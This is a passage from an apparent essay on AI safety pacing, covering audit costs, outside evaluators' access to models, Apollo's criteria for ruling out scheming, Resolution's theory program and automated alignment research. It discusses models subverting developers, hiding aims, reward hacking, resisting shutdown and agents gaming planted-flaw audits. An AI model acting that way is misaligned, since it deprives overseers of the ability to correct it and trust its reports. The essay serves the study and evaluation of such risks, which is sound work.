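| Behavioural audit with test awareness suppressed | Fitted into the 24-hour review | Weights |
| Descriptions of activations in words | Two copies of the model to train, then about 500 tokens per activation | Weights |
| Effects of training data on a reward model | About 2,000 processor-hours for 9 billion weights, plus retraining | Weights and training data |
| When a hidden structure formed | Unknown for a frontier model | Checkpoints from training |
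| Probability of a very rare failure, from the weights | No method yet for trained networks | A record of the whole training run |
| Whether the model's concept of harm matches ours | No procedure yet | Weights and a definition of the concept |
| Response to shutdown requests | 63,000 tests covered seven models | Ordinary use of the model |

The computation is often manageable. With 100 processors, the reward-model calculation would take 20 hours. The human work may also be manageable. Ruling out a sensitivity below 90% requires 29 misaligned models, which would be mixed with 29 sound ones. At the pace of Anthropic's rehearsal with saboteurs, five models in two hours, an auditor would need about 23 hours for all 58. Training the 29 misaligned models would take longer. The developer would have to make them from the new model, or make them in advance from its predecessor and trust that the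 result also holds for the new model.

ARC's method has to follow a model's training from the start, so waiting even a year after training would not help.

The proposed waits would also give theorists little extra time. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. In their model, the six-week delay to pre-training postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

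*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a similar result for a later milestone, superintelligence. A 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. Still, a wait of this length probably won't add the year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might.

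### Who can run the tests?

Most of the measurements need the model's weights, which only the developer has. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for scheming, argues that this is too late to address the risks from developers using the model internally before release.

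Outside evaluators gained more access to AI companies' models during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

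Outside evaluators may be allowed to see evidence that they can't publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's overall conclusions about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR could still disclose that the evidence had been redacted and say which findings depended on it. That compromise is reasonable for a verdict on one company, but it would be a poor one for a new white-box method, because other researchers need the details to check the method's error rates.

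Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out what evaluators should check. A developer should be able to say with confidence that:

1. training did not reward the model for subverting its developers;
2. strong evaluations suggest that it has no tendency to do so;
3. it never tried during internal use;
4. the developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

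An evaluator needs the training data and rewards to check the first of these, and singular learning theory might help by linking particular data to particular structures. Interpretability is relevant to the second and fourth. But there is no agreement on how much evidence would be enough. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He expects auditors to fall back on unprincipled judgments, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Better access would then lead to approval for models that should not have it. This risk is serious, but an auditor with the weights and a developer's promise to act on a bad result would still be better than one with neither.

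### Resolution's plan

Resolution, the nonprofit where Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist, is the largest attempt to develop the theory before the decisions fall due. It started in 2026 with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, including Daniel Murfet. It has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

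Public funding of academic work is slower and more thinly spread. The same UK team's Alignment Project opened in July 2025 and drew more than 800 applications. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total available at £27 million, for projects in fields from economics to learning theory.

Resolution wants reasons to expect a good outcome before anyone trains a superintelligence. These could come from a better scientific understanding of how training works, which could rule out some outcomes, or from an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare if training runs for long enough on enough data. Resolution hopes to prove such a guarantee under simplifying assumptions, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. It does not expect to prove one for neural networks themselves. As with the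 theorems about agents, a developer would need to know how much of the guarantee still holds when the assumptions are only approximately true.

Resolution says it knows of no single approach that is very likely to work, so it is building a portfolio. Candidates include singular learning theory, heuristic arguments, agent foundations and scalable oversight (methods such as debate, in which AI models help people supervise other models). If ten approaches each had a 10% chance of success and failed independently, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one would succeed. The real figure is probably lower, because one obstacle could defeat several approaches. For example, guarantees that hold for simple learners might not hold for large networks.

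The better argument for a portfolio is that one approach can fill a gap in another. Singular learning theory might show which changes to the data affect a model's structure, but not what that structure should be, which scalable oversight might help decide. A proof may show that debate is safe once both debaters play perfectly, but the proof is useless if training never produces perfect play. Learning theory might show whether training does. Resolution thinks separate groups exchange ideas like these too rarely. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, groups that shared ideas every six months would manage only a few rounds before then.

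Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff two years after its launch. If Anthropic kept to its 2026 pace, it would release another eight to twelve top models in that time. Resolution plans no large training runs of its own and expects that it may need strong security before a developer shares a frontier model with it. Unless a developer takes up its work, its results will therefore mostly come from smaller models, at stage 3 on the readiness scale. It chose to stay independent of developers partly so that it could sound the alarm if it found only obstacles.

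### Theory as a filter

The plan relies on AI to do much of the research. Resolution argues that theory makes this safer, because researchers can use proofs as well as experiments to reject bad ideas.

Suppose AI agents produce 10,000 research ideas, of which 500 are sound, and a filter judges both sound and unsound ideas correctly at the same rate:

| Filter | Sound ideas kept | Unsound ideas kept | Share of kept ideas that are sound |
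|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time | 300 | 3,800 | 7% |
| Right 77% of the time | 385 | 2,185 | 15% |
| Right 90% of the time | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| Two independent filters, each right 90% of the time | 405 | 95 | 81% |

A second good filter helps a great deal if it fails in different ways from the first, and proofs and experiments often fail differently. An experiment can succeed by luck on the cases someone tried, while a valid proof can rest on a false assumption about real networks. Resolution accepts that its proofs will concern toy versions of the problem, so even a formal proof will need experimental support.

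AI can now supply proofs. Resolution's launch announcement pointed to an AI refutation of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and progress has been much faster since. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, along with a version that a computer can check. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics within six months, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). A theorist who can state a conjecture precisely now has a good chance of finding out whether it is true.

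### Automated alignment research

AI agents can also do experimental alignment research if they have a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known problems, including sycophancy, reward hacking and deception. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, and saw the model's scores on several benchmarks. The agents shared their findings and continued for up to 48 hours. Another Claude model checked their code for shortcuts such as training on test data.

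The best methods improved on the original model for all ten problems, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. On the seven problems for which people submitted ideas, the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. At about $4 an hour per agent, a team of five would cost roughly $130 in model use over that time, less than the $150 the study paid a human researcher per hour.

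The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the finding as evidence for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks and agents search for methods. In an earlier project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also found that agents outperformed people, in this case at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

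These results are impressive, but the agents worked on problems that came with a way to measure success. The deception benchmarks test whether a model under pressure states something it knows to be false, but they can't show whether it is hiding its aims from its developer. When the agents worked to improve a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over to others, so even a measurable problem needs several good measures.

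According to Chen and colleagues, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) argues that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that people struggle to supervise, because flawed human judgment lets its errors through. This can happen even if the AI isn't scheming. Suppose a hundred automated studies conclude that a model is honest, but all of them rely on a probe that misses one kind of deception. Their agreement would look like strong confirmation, but it would provide almost no more evidence than a single study. Resolution cites the same paper and says it is not confident that automation will work in time.

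Someone also has to choose which studies to run. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by a Claude model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals on which researchers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best model, Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

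With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would match Fable 5's score about 4% of the time, and the best of 20 such people would match it more than half the time. In Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so models had little consensus to learn from. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. TASTE is therefore weak evidence that models have poor judgment, but it gives no reason to trust them to choose a research program's direction. It covers only experimental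 proposals, and theoretical ones may be harder to judge.

### Proofs, definitions and access

Automation will help the programs unequally, because they lack different things. Help could come within months where a program needs a proof. ARC has a precise conjecture to prove about how its estimator's error grows with a network's depth. Singular learning theory needs results about gradient descent rather than an ideal Bayesian learner. Thornley's theorem about neutral agents needs an error bound, so that researchers could say how much an almost neutral model might still give up to avoid shutdown. A disproof could be just as useful, for example if it showed that no version of debate can overcome the flaw Barnes found.

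Definitions are harder to speed up, and Resolution suggests that choosing good ones may be the hardest part of mathematics. An AI can't prove a theorem about a catastrophe until someone defines "catastrophe". ARC has not settled what form an explanation should take, and Wentworth doesn't yet know how natural latents combine into a concept like harm. Researchers of goal-directedness disagree about whether there is anything objective to measure.

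AI can still help by finding counterexamples to bad definitions. It could probably find many in a day, so a theorist who once tried a few definitions a year could try dozens. But even if no one can find a counterexample to a definition, it may still fail to capture what people mean by harm. Someone has to judge whether it does, and the results from TASTE suggest that a model should not yet make that judgment alone.

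Interpretability and the data-weighting methods from singular learning theory mostly need access to models. They already work on some trained models, and automated agents could try to improve their scores on measures such as the share of hidden behaviours an investigator finds in AuditBench. But the agents might get very good at finding only planted flaws. Anthropic could check for that by giving METR's embedded team a blind test on saved copies of early Mythos Preview versions, whose flaws arose naturally. The test would need no new theorem or definition, and it could be finished well before Anthropic has to decide about the model it plans to start training in January.
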